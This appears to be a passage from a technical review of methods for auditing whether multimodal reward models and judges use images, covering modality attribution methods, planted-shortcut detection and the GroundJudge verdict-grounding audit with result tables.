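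The result also depends on which layer an auditor measures. Paruchuri and colleagues replaced each token's hidden state with the nearest of 256 typical states, which removes fine detail but keeps the general kind of content. Across seven models and six visual tasks, doing this to the text lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points, and doing it to the image lowered it by 6.5. The text included the question and the answer options, so damaging it would hurt even a model that relied fully on the image. They also changed the text at layer 12 but the image at layer 16. In an exploratory test at different depths, removing detail from the image lowered accuracy by 22 points right after the image encoder but by only 2 at layer 16. Measuring only at layer 16 would make the image seem almost irrelevant, even though the model needed its details earlier.

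## How often attributions name the right modality when it is known

To check an attribution method, a researcher needs a model whose reliance on the image and the text is already known. That reliance is unknown in ordinary models, and the usual insertion and deletion tests are a poor substitute for knowing it. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) used such tests to rank eight attribution methods on three vision-language models, first by removing parts of the image and then by removing words. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, so a method's rank on one test did not predict its rank on the other. They attribute this to redundancy between the image and the text: if the question's wording gives away the answer, removing the most important part of the image changes nothing, and a perfect attribution can score no better than a random one.

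Hasić and colleagues trained one classifier that could succeed only by using the image and another that could succeed only by using the text, so the right modality was known for each. They then checked which modality each attribution method ranked first. InterSHAP and their own new method were right every time, while several well-known methods ranked the same modality first for both classifiers.

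### Digit classifiers with one useful modality

Each input pairs a picture of a colored handwritten digit with a short text record containing a number. Hasić and colleagues chose the digit and the number independently, so neither predicts the other. The image-biased classifier has to report the digit, the text-biased classifier has to report the number, and a third, balanced classifier has to report both. Each classifier consists of Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google with 4 billion parameters, and a small network that turns the last token's hidden state into class scores. This design resembles a reward model with a scalar head, except that it outputs one score per class instead of a single score.

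The image-biased classifier was right on 95.4% of test inputs and the text-biased one on 100%. With ten equally common digits, a classifier that saw only the text record would be right about 10% of the time, so the image-biased classifier must rely on the image. The text could still slightly affect its scores, so the test checks which modality a method ranks first, not whether its percentages are correct.

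### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

The new method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), uses edited versions of the input as reference inputs. Two diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise or masks, propose changes to the image and the text. The search favors changes that make the original prediction less likely. It accepts an edit once the classifier's prediction changes and the new prediction stays the same across several slightly different reconstructions of the edited image.

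CMA then forms all four combinations of the original and edited inputs and records the log-odds of the original prediction for each. In this made-up example, the image-biased classifier has correctly identified a 7.

| Image | Text | Log-odds of "7" |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | Edited | −3.4 |
| Original | Edited | 4.8 |
| Edited | Original | −3.0 |
| Original | Original | 5.0 |

Restoring the original image alone adds 8.2, and restoring the original text alone adds 0.4. Restoring both adds 8.4, which is 0.2 less than the sum of the two, so the interaction term is −0.2. In absolute value, the image accounts for 93% of the total, the text for 5% and the interaction for 2%. This is the Shapley-Taylor calculation, averaged over several edits when the search finds more than one.

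The search needs the classifier's scores but not its weights, and takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU. It also influences the result, because CMA can edit both modalities but doesn't have to. If it changes only the digit, restoring the text has no effect, so the text's share is exactly zero.

### Hit rates

Hasić and colleagues ran each method on 100 inputs per classifier, with three random seeds. A hit means the method gave the larger share of the attribution to the modality the classifier needed. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by masking random sets of inputs, and MultiViz combines several measures of importance and interaction.

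| Method | Image-biased: image share (%) | Image-biased: hits (%) | Text-biased: image share (%) | Text-biased: hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 83.9 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 12.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1 | 99.7 | 51.6 | 40.0 |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0 | 28.0 | 35.4 | 97.0 |
| EAGLE | 55.9 | 67.7 | 30.7 | 93.7 |
| MultiViz | 51.7 | 57.3 | 26.5 | 100.0 |
| InterSHAP | 91.2 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 |
| CMA | 87.7 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 |

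A high hit rate on one classifier is weak evidence by itself, because a method that always named the image would score 100% on the first classifier and 0% on the second, averaging 50%. Input×Gradient averages 53%, MM-SHAP 63% and KernelSHAP 70%. Input×Gradient and KernelSHAP lean toward the image, and MM-SHAP leans toward the text.

MM-SHAP gave text the larger share even for a classifier that could succeed only by using the image. This bias toward text weakens the earlier evidence that text-generating models rely mostly on text. Parcalabescu and Frank noted that earlier studies disagreed about whether vision-language models rely more on text or on images. Measurement methods with different biases could alone produce that disagreement.

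Every method gave the image a larger share for the image-biased classifier than for the text-biased one, although the difference was only 7 points for Input×Gradient and 10 for MM-SHAP. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs could therefore help an auditor tell which relies more on the image, even if the method's individual shares are misleading.

For two modalities, InterSHAP and CMA calculate the same terms and differ mainly in their reference inputs. InterSHAP did equally well without generated edits, so the edits can't explain why these two methods did better than the others. They more likely did better because they replace a whole modality at a time, while the weaker methods add up values for many small parts.

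Hasić and colleagues designed the task and ran the competing methods themselves, which may have favored CMA. EAGLE, for example, originally ranked only image regions, so using it on text required an extension. InterSHAP's perfect score is more convincing than CMA's because the researchers had no reason to favor it.

### Comparing words with pixels

A sum of attribution values over many small parts depends on how the method divides the input. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on models that read documents from their text, layout and appearance. A longer word has more tokens, so its values add up to more. The paper corrects for this by multiplying each part's total by the size of the smallest part divided by that part's size. For example, the total for a three-token word is divided by three. In these models, a 16-by-16-pixel patch in three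 colors contains 768 numbers, the same as one token, so neither a patch nor a one-token word needs scaling.

This correction makes individual words and patches comparable, but not whole modalities, because a 224×224-pixel image still has 196 such patches, while a caption may have ten words.

In tests by Saifullah and colleagues, the most faithful method overall was occlusion, which replaces one part of the input at a time and measures how the output changes. Ky and colleagues found that Input×Gradient was only slightly better than random at finding parts of the image and text that interact. Its average score was 0.090, compared with 0.073 for random attributions and 0.102 for the best method. Their measure captures only these interactions, so it can't be used to test whether a method recognizes a model that uses the image alone.

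Input×Gradient did better in an older study. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) tested 16 methods on a brain tumor classifier that uses four kinds of MRI scan. They ranked the scans by how much each contributed to the classifier's accuracy, and compared this ranking with each method's. Input×Gradient agreed best, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.60 for occlusion. The four scans have the same size and format, so the methods didn't have to compare words with pixels. This fits the explanation that Input×Gradient fails on image and text because their values aren't on a common scale.

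Finding the right modality was also easier than finding the right feature within it. Jin and colleagues trained a second classifier on synthetic tumors whose shape always matched the label in one type of scan and matched it 70% of the time in another. When the two scans disagreed, the classifier followed the first scan almost every time. But the best attribution method placed only 49% of its weight for that scan on the tumor, and Input×Gradient placed 23%.

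### When the answer depends on both inputs

A reward model needs both modalities to check a caption against a photograph, and the digit results don't show how well a method measures that joint use. The closest test comes from the InterSHAP paper, in which Wenderoth and colleagues used an XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two hidden yes-or-no values is 1. When each modality holds one of the values, neither modality alone gives any information about the output, as with the red and blue fences.

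They first applied InterSHAP to the function itself, whose true interaction they knew, and then to neural networks trained on the same data.

| Model and version of InterSHAP | One modality is enough (%) | Both are necessary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact function, averaged before taking absolute values | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Exact function, one example at a time | 1.8 | 96.9 |
| Trained network, averaged before taking absolute values | 0.2 | 98.0 |
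| Trained network, one example at a time | 3.4 | 85.8 |

The version that handles one example at a time is safer for preference pairs, but it was less accurate here. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute the small errors on the exact function to masking, and the larger errors on the trained network to real differences in how the network treats individual examples.

Two groups found problems with SHAPE, which calculates contributions from a model's accuracy on a whole dataset. Hasić and colleagues report that it assigned 88% of the image-biased classifier's performance to interaction between modalities, although that classifier needs only the image. Wenderoth and colleagues tested SHAPE where one modality was enough, and it measured 1.6% interaction for the exact function but 16.5% for a network trained on the same data.

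InterSHAP's result for tasks that require every modality fell from 98% with two modalities to 89% with three and 64% with four. Part of the decline reflects a real change in the tasks, because the larger versions of the function output 1 only when exactly one value is 1, so two 1s settle the answer whatever the remaining values are. The networks also learned the larger versions less well. Wenderoth and colleagues couldn't rule out an error in InterSHAP itself, so an auditor who treats the image, question and answers as three modalities has less evidence that its results are accurate.

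### Planted shortcuts

Hasić and colleagues also tested whether attributions can identify individual decisions that follow a shortcut. They trained a digit classifier on data in which 2% of the images had a small corner marker that always meant the label was 0. In 2% of the text records, a line starting with "Site:" revealed the label. A second classifier labeled chest X-rays, paired with reports, as normal or abnormal, and 6% of its training cases had a hospital marker in the image that always meant the label was abnormal.

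They then added these shortcuts to cases where the other evidence pointed to a different answer. The classifiers followed the corner marker 83% of the time, the text line 77% and the hospital marker 97%. The detection tests included only cases where the classifier followed the shortcut.

The detector compares a decision's attribution with those of a reference group of 200 digits or 100 X-rays, and flags the decision as unusual if its attribution is far from its 25th-nearest neighbor in that group. AUROC measures how well this separates shortcut decisions from ordinary ones. The last three columns show how well each method located the shortcut, measured as the area shared by the highlighted region and the shortcut divided by the total area the two cover.

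| Method | AUROC, digits | AUROC, X-rays | Location, corner marker | Location, text line | Location, hospital marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | – | – | – |
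| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

InterSHAP again matched CMA at detection, so the generated edits mainly help with location, which InterSHAP doesn't attempt. EAGLE detected nearly all the hospital markers, although it had recognized the image-biased digit classifier only 68% of the time. Detection requires only that an attribution differ from the usual ones, so consistently favoring one modality hurts a method less here. With MM-SHAP, shortcut decisions looked more typical than ordinary ones.

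An auditor has to choose a threshold for flagging decisions. At 10%, CMA flags a decision if its attribution is more unusual than those of about 90% of the reference group. The table gives the share of decisions flagged at three thresholds.

| Decisions | 5% threshold | 10% threshold | 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no shortcut | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Digits, corner marker | 86.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
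| Digits, text line | 61.9 | 73.8 | 81.0 |
| X-rays, no shortcut | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| X-rays, hospital marker | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The shortcuts stood out because they changed the usual balance between image and text shares. The average image share was 19% for X-rays without the marker and 78% for those with it. For digits, the corner marker raised the image share from 40% to 75%, and the text line raised the text share from 41% to 73%.

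These rates come from very few inputs. Each digit group started with 15 and each X-ray group with 10, before Hasić and colleagues removed cases where the classifier ignored the shortcut. The 4.4% in the first row would correspond to two false alarms in 45 runs (15 inputs with three seeds each).

An auditor should also expect more false alarms at the 10% threshold than the zeros reported here. By definition, this threshold flags about 10% of the reference group, but only 4% of that group contained a shortcut, so at least 6% of the group would be false alarms. New inputs of the same kind should produce false alarms at a similar rate. At that rate, 25 inputs without a shortcut would produce none about one time in five.

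A shortcut that affects most of a reward model's decisions would look typical, so this detector could miss it.

### Corrupted inputs and a commercial model

An attribution should also change as an input loses information. Hasić and colleagues tested this on the balanced digit classifier and on X-rays without a planted shortcut, replacing image pixels with the background color or masking words in steps of 10%. As one modality lost information, its CMA share fell toward 0% and the other's rose toward 100%.

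A completely blank image is identical to its reference, so the end point was certain in advance, as it was with Kamalov's false zero for missing patient data. The gradual decline before that point is more informative, but Hasić and colleagues present it only as evidence that CMA responds to corruption, not as evidence that its attributions are faithful.

They also tried CMA on Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model they could access only through its API. They gave it 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a photograph, a description and five possible answers. The API returned the probability of each answer, which is enough to calculate log-odds.

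| Length of description | Cases | Image (%) | Text (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 41.8 | 29.8 | 28.4 |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8 | 36.9 | 38.3 |
| Long | 15 | 16.1 | 52.7 | 31.2 |

Cases with more text tended to have a larger text share, as expected, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Nobody knows the correct shares for these cases, and cases with long descriptions may differ from those with short ones in other ways. Shortening the same description in steps would be a better test. The experiment shows that an auditor can apply CMA to a commercial judge if its API returns the probabilities of the possible verdicts.

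### Shortcuts that use both modalities

A model can take a shortcut and still use the image. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of the same model to answer questions about grids of colored shapes, such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. In one training set, every red square was on the side the question asked about, so the model could ignore position and count all the red squares. The other set also had red squares on the other side. The model trained on the first set scored 100% on data of that kind but 49% on data like the second set.

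The attribution methods mostly failed to distinguish the shortcut model from the one that had learned to use position. MultiViz placed about 44% of its weight on the relevant objects for both models. MultiSHAP placed more weight on them for the shortcut model (69%) than for the position model (62%). EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's performance to cross-modal interaction.

EMAP's result may be correct, although Belsare and colleagues count it as an error. Counting red squares requires both the words "red squares" and the image, so the shortcut model does combine the two. The paper also describes EMAP as a search for the smallest change that alters a prediction, which is a different method, so its EMAP figures may not be reliable.

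InterSHAP's interaction share fell from 92% to 63% as the number of reference objects in each question rose from one to three. Belsare and colleagues expected the share to rise because harder questions need more reasoning across modalities. But the share measures how much of the output depends on having both inputs, which doesn't necessarily increase with the number of reasoning steps.

A reward model could take the same kind of shortcut. Suppose the better caption is "two brown horses beside a red fence" and the worse one is "two red horses beside a brown fence". A reward model that only checks whether the photograph contains horses, a fence, brown and red would score both captions equally. It would still respond correctly if the fence became blue, and its attributions could show a large interaction between image and text.

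### From classifiers to preference pairs

All these tests used classifiers or question-answering models, which have no preference margin. In the digit tests, one modality was irrelevant, so a correct attribution only had to name the other. A reward model always needs the text, so naming the dominant modality isn't enough. The XOR test is more relevant, but its inputs were lists of about 100 numbers rather than photographs and sentences.

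CMA could in principle explain a judge that answers A or B, since the log-odds of its choice is the margin. But the search could almost always reverse that choice by rewriting the captions, for example by inserting an obvious mistake into the better one. If the search left the photograph unchanged, the image's share would be zero even for a judge that had checked the fence's color. An auditor can prevent this by keeping both captions fixed and editing only the photograph. Only two of the four combinations then remain, the original photograph and the edited one, and the measurement becomes a behavioral test.

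## Editing the image so that the right verdict changes

An auditor can keep a written answer fixed, edit the image so that the answer changes from false to true, and check whether the judge's verdict changes to match. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, ran this test on nine judges with an audit called GroundJudge. Verdicts often did not change to match the edit, even for judges that could usually tell the correct answer from the false one on the original image. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a judge ignores the image. The paper also estimates how many edits the judges missed, but that estimate depends on assumptions that several of the paper's results contradict.

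### The test on one chart

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in 2015, and a correct answer gives that figure. The auditor writes a corrupted copy of the answer that gives 60 instead and uses 60 in every later step, so only the chart reveals the error. The judge should reject the corrupted answer when it is paired with the original chart. The auditor then redraws the bar at 60 and resubmits the corrupted answer. The answer is now correct, so the judge should accept it.

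A verdict can also change because the judge is unstable. To measure this, GroundJudge re-encodes the original image without changing what it shows, and counts how many verdicts change anyway. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the difference between the two rates:

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the truth-flipping edit − share that change after the harmless re-encoding

If 50 of 100 verdicts change after the edit and 5 change after the re-encoding, the VGS is 0.45. A judge that ignores images scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. VGS measures whether the verdict depends on the relevant part of the image, not whether the verdict is right, so a judge that is always wrong also scores 1. Such a judge accepts the corrupted answer on the original chart and rejects it on the edited one.

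The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR) is the share of charts on which the judge scores the correct answer above the corrupted one. Computing it requires only the original version of each chart.

### Two explanations for a low VGS

Redrawing the bar can change the verdict only if it changes the value the judge reads from the chart. If the judge still reads 40, it will still reject the answer 60. A judge that ignores the chart will also keep its verdict, so both get a low VGS. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound.

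Here, "the reading" means only the value that the verdict depends on, not everything the network encodes. The network might encode the bar's new height but base its verdict on a stronger expectation, like the vision-language models that encoded a blue banana but answered "yellow". The reading would then stay at 40, and VGS would be low too.

### Estimating how many edits the judge missed

GEDR doesn't require the judge to notice an edit, so comparing it with VGS can help to separate the two explanations. The comparison relies on four assumptions:

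- The verdict depends on the image only through whether the judge's reading matches the value in the answer, and a match always gives a more favorable verdict than a mismatch.
- The judge scores both answers by the same rule, so their wording makes no other difference.
- A judge that misreads the original chart never happens to read the false value in the corrupted answer.
- Any randomness in the judge is the same for every version of the image.

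On the original chart, the judge then scores the correct answer higher exactly when it reads the bar correctly. GEDR therefore equals its reading accuracy on original charts. The corrupted answer never matches the judge's reading before the edit, and matches it afterward exactly when the judge reads the new value correctly. The share of verdicts that change after the edit therefore equals the judge's reading accuracy on edited charts. VGS is this share minus the harmless-change rate, so:

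GEDR − VGS = accuracy on original charts − accuracy on edited charts + harmless-change rate

Khanbayov and Kurban call the difference between the two accuracies the edit-miss rate:

edit-miss rate = (GEDR − VGS) − harmless-change rate

If GEDR is 0.80 in the example above, the edit-miss rate is (0.80 − 0.45) − 0.05, or 30%. Because VGS already subtracts the harmless changes, the formula simplifies to GEDR minus the share of verdicts that changed after the edit, or 0.80 − 0.50.

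The name is slightly misleading, because the formula gives a net difference. A judge that correctly reads 80 of 100 original charts and 50 of the edited ones may have gone from right to wrong on 30 to 50 charts, depending on how many it misread before the edit and read correctly afterward.

The formula also predicts that VGS won't exceed GEDR unless the edit makes the value easier to read.

### When GEDR proves that a judge uses the image

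A judge that ignores the image can separate the two answers only by their wording. If the auditor has matched the wording well, such a judge is equally likely to prefer either answer, so its expected GEDR is:

(1 − share of ties) / 2

With no ties this is 0.5, and with 20% ties it is 0.4. A GEDR reliably above 0.5 therefore proves that the judge uses the image, however low its VGS. A GEDR below 0.5 doesn't prove the opposite, because a judge may use the image and still give both answers the same score on many charts. The check is easy to run because it needs no edited images, and developers who train judges on answers with planted errors already have suitable material.

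The proof fails if a judge can detect the error from the wording alone, which is hard to prevent. One of GroundJudge's datasets consists of ScienceQA questions that show a map of the United States with one state highlighted and ask for its capital. In the first version, judges without the map had a GEDR of nearly 1, because the answers named the state. Removing the name from the answers didn't help, because the question also named the state. Even after Khanbayov and Kurban fixed the question, the false capital was rarely among the multiple-choice options, so a judge could rule it out without the map. Fixing this as well cut the dataset from 48 questions to 22.

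They then ran the five open-weight judges without images on all four datasets. The highest GEDR of any judge was 0.51 on ChartQA, 0.50 on MathVista, 0.60 on HallusionBench and 0.64 on ScienceQA. They found none of these rates clearly above 0.5, but the samples are too small to rule out remaining leakage.

### Results for nine judges

Most of the evidence comes from 100 ChartQA charts and 104 HallusionBench items, which have yes-or-no answers and test for hallucinations and visual illusions. Human reviewers checked 50 edits in each of these primary datasets and found them all valid. The two secondary datasets are the 22 maps and 16 MathVista bar charts with yes-or-no comparisons. Khanbayov and Kurban also tried recoloring objects in ordinary photographs, but dropped that dataset because only 70% of the edits were valid after seven rounds of fixes.

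| Judge | ChartQA VGS | ChartQA GEDR | HallusionBench VGS | HallusionBench GEDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
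| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

VGS was lower than GEDR in all 18 combinations of judge and primary dataset, by an average of 0.32. In 17 of the 18, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. On the secondary datasets, the two scores tied three times, and VGS was higher once, when Qwen2.5-VL had a VGS of 0.44 and a GEDR of 0.38 on MathVista, a difference of one chart out of 16.

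VisualPRM-8B is the only model in the audit trained as a reward model. It averaged 0.57 on VGS and 0.85 on GEDR over the four datasets, higher on both than any of the seven older general-purpose judges. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine models, averaged 0.70 and 0.87. A trained reward model can therefore make good use of images, at least when a single visible fact decides the verdict. One model isn't enough to show that reward training led to the higher scores. VisualPRM-8B also scores reasoning step by step, unlike the scalar models that Li and colleagues found to be nearly as accurate without images.

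### How many edits did the judges really miss?

The formula gives a median edit-miss rate of 31% on the primary datasets. The median ratio of accuracy on edited images to accuracy on originals is 54%. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude from this ratio that the typical judge acts on barely half of the edits it could otherwise read.

But the formula doesn't apply to half of these results. HallusionBench and MathVista are binary, so a judge that misreads the image always picks the false value, which the third assumption rules out. ChartQA is the only primary dataset that satisfies this assumption, and its published scores alone give a median of 60%.

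The formula also counts every correct preference as a correct reading, even a lucky guess. Suppose a judge reads the same 30 of 100 charts correctly before and after the edit. On the other 70, it prefers one answer because of some accident of wording, and that answer is correct about half the time. Its GEDR is then 0.65 and its VGS is 0.30. The formula gives an edit-miss rate of 35%, although the judge missed no edit on a chart it could read. LLaVA-OneVision's ChartQA results look similar, with a GEDR of 0.65 and 24% of verdicts changing after the edit. Without images, GEDR on ChartQA ranged from 0.00 to 0.51 among the open-weight judges, so guessing could account for much of the gap for some judges and none of it for others.

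Wording affected the scores on MathVista. Three of the four judges examined gave correct answers ending in "yes" about 7 to 9 points out of 10, but correct answers ending in "no" only 3 to 5.

If the judges were missing edits because the changes were hard to see, the size of the edit should also matter. Khanbayov and Kurban redrew the ChartQA bars at several heights to make 511 edited charts, and tested four open-weight judges. They expected larger changes to produce a higher VGS, but for three judges the score stayed flat or fell. It rose significantly only for Llama 3.2 Vision, whose highest and lowest scores differed by just 0.027. Subtle edits therefore seem unlikely to be the main reason verdicts often stay the same.

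### The six false alarms

Suppose an auditor flags any judge with a VGS below 0.20 as not using the image. In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the auditor would flag a judge whose GEDR is above one half, and Khanbayov and Kurban count all six as certified false alarms. They give no intervals for GEDR, so the last column below shows how often guessing without ties would produce a GEDR at least as high.

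| Judge and dataset | VGS | GEDR | Chance from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, ScienceQA | 0.00 | 1.00 | under 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HallusionBench | 0.19 | 0.71 | under 0.1% |
| InternVL3, HallusionBench | 0.15 | 0.58 | 7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, HallusionBench | 0.15 | 0.56 | 14% |
| InternVL3, MathVista | 0.06 | 0.56 | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, ChartQA | −0.05 | 0.51 | 46% |

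Only the top two certificates are convincing. For Claude, the 95% interval for VGS ran from 0.12 to 0.27, so VGS alone showed that the image affected its verdicts. Llama on ScienceQA is therefore the only clear case where an auditor would need GEDR to avoid a mistake. Llama scored the correct answer higher on all 22 maps, but its verdict never changed after an edit.

A scoring threshold probably explains this case. GroundJudge compares raw scores to calculate GEDR, but for VGS it first converts the score of a single answer to accept or reject. Llama's average score on ScienceQA fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit but rarely crossed the threshold. Its verdict also stayed the same on every question when GroundJudge blanked the map or swapped it for another one, which can't be because the change was too subtle to notice.

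The certificate is still valid, because Llama did use the map. But the formula would put Llama's edit-miss rate at 100%, which a direct check contradicts. When Khanbayov and Kurban asked four judges what each image showed, Llama's result on ScienceQA was 86 percentage points away from what the formula implies. They describe this as a gap between GEDR and reading accuracy on the original maps, which would make that accuracy only 14%. They attribute the gap to the threshold, which affects VGS but not GEDR. The formula fails for this judge whichever of the two numbers is wrong.

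An auditor can avoid the threshold by scoring both answers on both versions of the image and checking whether the margin between their scores changes sign. But if a developer filters data with a fixed cutoff, the thresholded verdict is the right one to test. In that case, Llama's VGS of 0 correctly indicates that the filter would keep the same answers whatever the map showed.

### A prediction for Qwen3-VL

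Khanbayov and Kurban developed their theory to explain results they had already seen. To test it on a new model, Qwen3-VL-8B, they wrote down their prediction that VGS would not exceed GEDR, then ran the audit.

| Dataset | VGS | GEDR | Harmless-change rate | Edit-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| HallusionBench | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| MathVista | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
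| ScienceQA | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The prediction held on all four datasets, but a judge that ignores the image and guesses would also satisfy it, because its VGS would be 0 and its GEDR about 0.5.

On ChartQA, Qwen3-VL's verdict changed on 15 charts after the edit and on 11 after the harmless re-encoding. No certificate applies, because the GEDR of 0.21 is below one half. The edit-miss rate is only 6%, so missed edits can't explain the low VGS. The judge rarely scored the correct answer above the corrupted one even on the original chart. It may have misread the bars, ignored them, or given both answers the same score, and GroundJudge can't distinguish these cases. Any of them makes the judge a poor choice for checking values in charts.

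On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL has no certificate either, but its VGS of 0.31 is evidence that the image affects its verdicts. A high VGS can show that a judge uses the image even when GEDR can't.

### Choosing among several answers

Neither score predicted how often judges chose a wrong answer. Khanbayov and Kurban had eight judges pick the best of several answers to each question, a small version of best-of-N selection. The wrong answers for ChartQA included bar values 25% or 50% away from the true one. The paper gives two ranges for the judges' error rates on ChartQA, 11% to 71% and 8% to 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best and Llama 3.2 Vision did worst in both. VisualPRM-8B chose a wrong answer 42% of the time, although only Gemini 3.5 Flash had a higher average VGS.

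The rank correlation between VGS and the rate of wrong choices was 0.00 on ChartQA and −0.42 on ScienceQA. For GEDR it was +0.60 and −0.66, so judges that were better at detecting errors tended to make more wrong choices on ChartQA and fewer on ScienceQA. With eight judges, neither GEDR correlation is distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12 and 0.086).

The way the experiment handled ties makes the result hard to interpret. Llama gave every MathVista answer the same score, yet it is recorded as always choosing the correct one. That is possible only if ties went to the correct answer. The same rule would explain how Claude did best on ChartQA with a GEDR of only 0.21. Judges therefore get credit for failing to distinguish between answers, which could hide a real link between grounding and good selection.

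### Blank and mismatched images

GroundJudge also replaced each image with a blank one and with an image from another question.

| Judges | Verdicts changed, blank image (%) | Verdicts changed, mismatched image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four proprietary judges | 77 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 90 | 33 |
| Four general open-weight judges | 24 | 41 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 73 | 60 |

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that the proprietary judges respond partly to whether an image is present, not only to what it shows. Across the nine judges, the response to a blank image had a correlation of 0.54 with VGS, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few judges. Blanking the image is therefore a poor substitute for a truth-flipping edit.

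*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of an image's presence more directly, using a task where the image should make no difference. Thirteen judges chose one of four labels for whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was literal or figurative in a sentence. The prompt told them to ignore any image. Adding a picture of the meaning used in the sentence changed 20.5% of labels, and a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. When the two pictures led to different labels, the labels differed in the direction of the meaning shown only 37% of the time.

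Some of these changes may reflect general sensitivity to the prompt, because deleting the instruction to ignore the image changed 11.6% of labels with the picture left in place. Newer models were steadier. Adding a picture changed 9% to 10% of labels for GPT-5.2 and 11% to 12% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while deleting the instruction changed about 8%. An image can change a fifth of a judge's labels with little effect on their average agreement with the human labels, which was 54.4% with no picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one.

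### Why accuracy barely drops without the image

In GroundJudge, replacing the image with a blank one changed an average of 60% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 80% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. When Zou and colleagues removed the images from preference benchmarks, the same two models lost only 1 to 3 points of accuracy.

These results are compatible because GroundJudge tests verdicts on single answers, while the benchmarks test choices between two answers. If a blank image lowers both answers' scores equally, both verdicts can change from accept to reject, but the difference between the scores stays the same, and so does the choice.

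Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such a shift in newer judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, they had judges accept or reject single answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures likely to cause hallucinations. They repeated the test with blank images on 11 judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, real image (%) | Wrong answers rejected, blank image (%) | Correct answers rejected, real image (%) | Correct answers rejected, blank image (%) |
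|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 judges | 42.6 | 59.9 | 25.9 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6 | 80.2 | 20.7 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7 | 58.3 | 7.1 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 52.1 | 6.1 | 47.6 |

With a blank image, the judges rejected more answers, both wrong and correct. On an equal mix of the two, at least 23% of verdicts changed on average, while average accuracy fell only from 58% to 53%. Results varied widely between judges. Accuracy fell by 15 points for Gemini 3 Flash, which was much better than the others at telling correct answers from wrong ones when it had the image.

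Verdict changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in average accuracy. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that grade how well AI agents operate computers, varied which screenshots the judge received. Accuracy moved by less than half a point, but 5% to 7% of verdicts changed. Some of these would probably have changed on a second run with the same screenshots. Still, a change that doesn't affect a benchmark average can matter when each verdict becomes a training label.

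GroundJudge's correct and corrupted answers differ in one visible fact, so a judge needs the image to tell which is correct. In many benchmark pairs, a judge can pick the better answer from the wording alone.

The evidence is thinnest for scalar reward models trained on preference pairs. Li and colleagues removed the image from such models, but no published audit appears to have tested them with truth-flipping edits. GroundJudge includes one trained reward model, and its only recent models are Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. Khanbayov and Kurban didn't test MJ1, the judge with the highest average on Multimodal RewardBench 2 in the March 2026 comparison.

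## Planting visual errors and misleading text in what the judge reads

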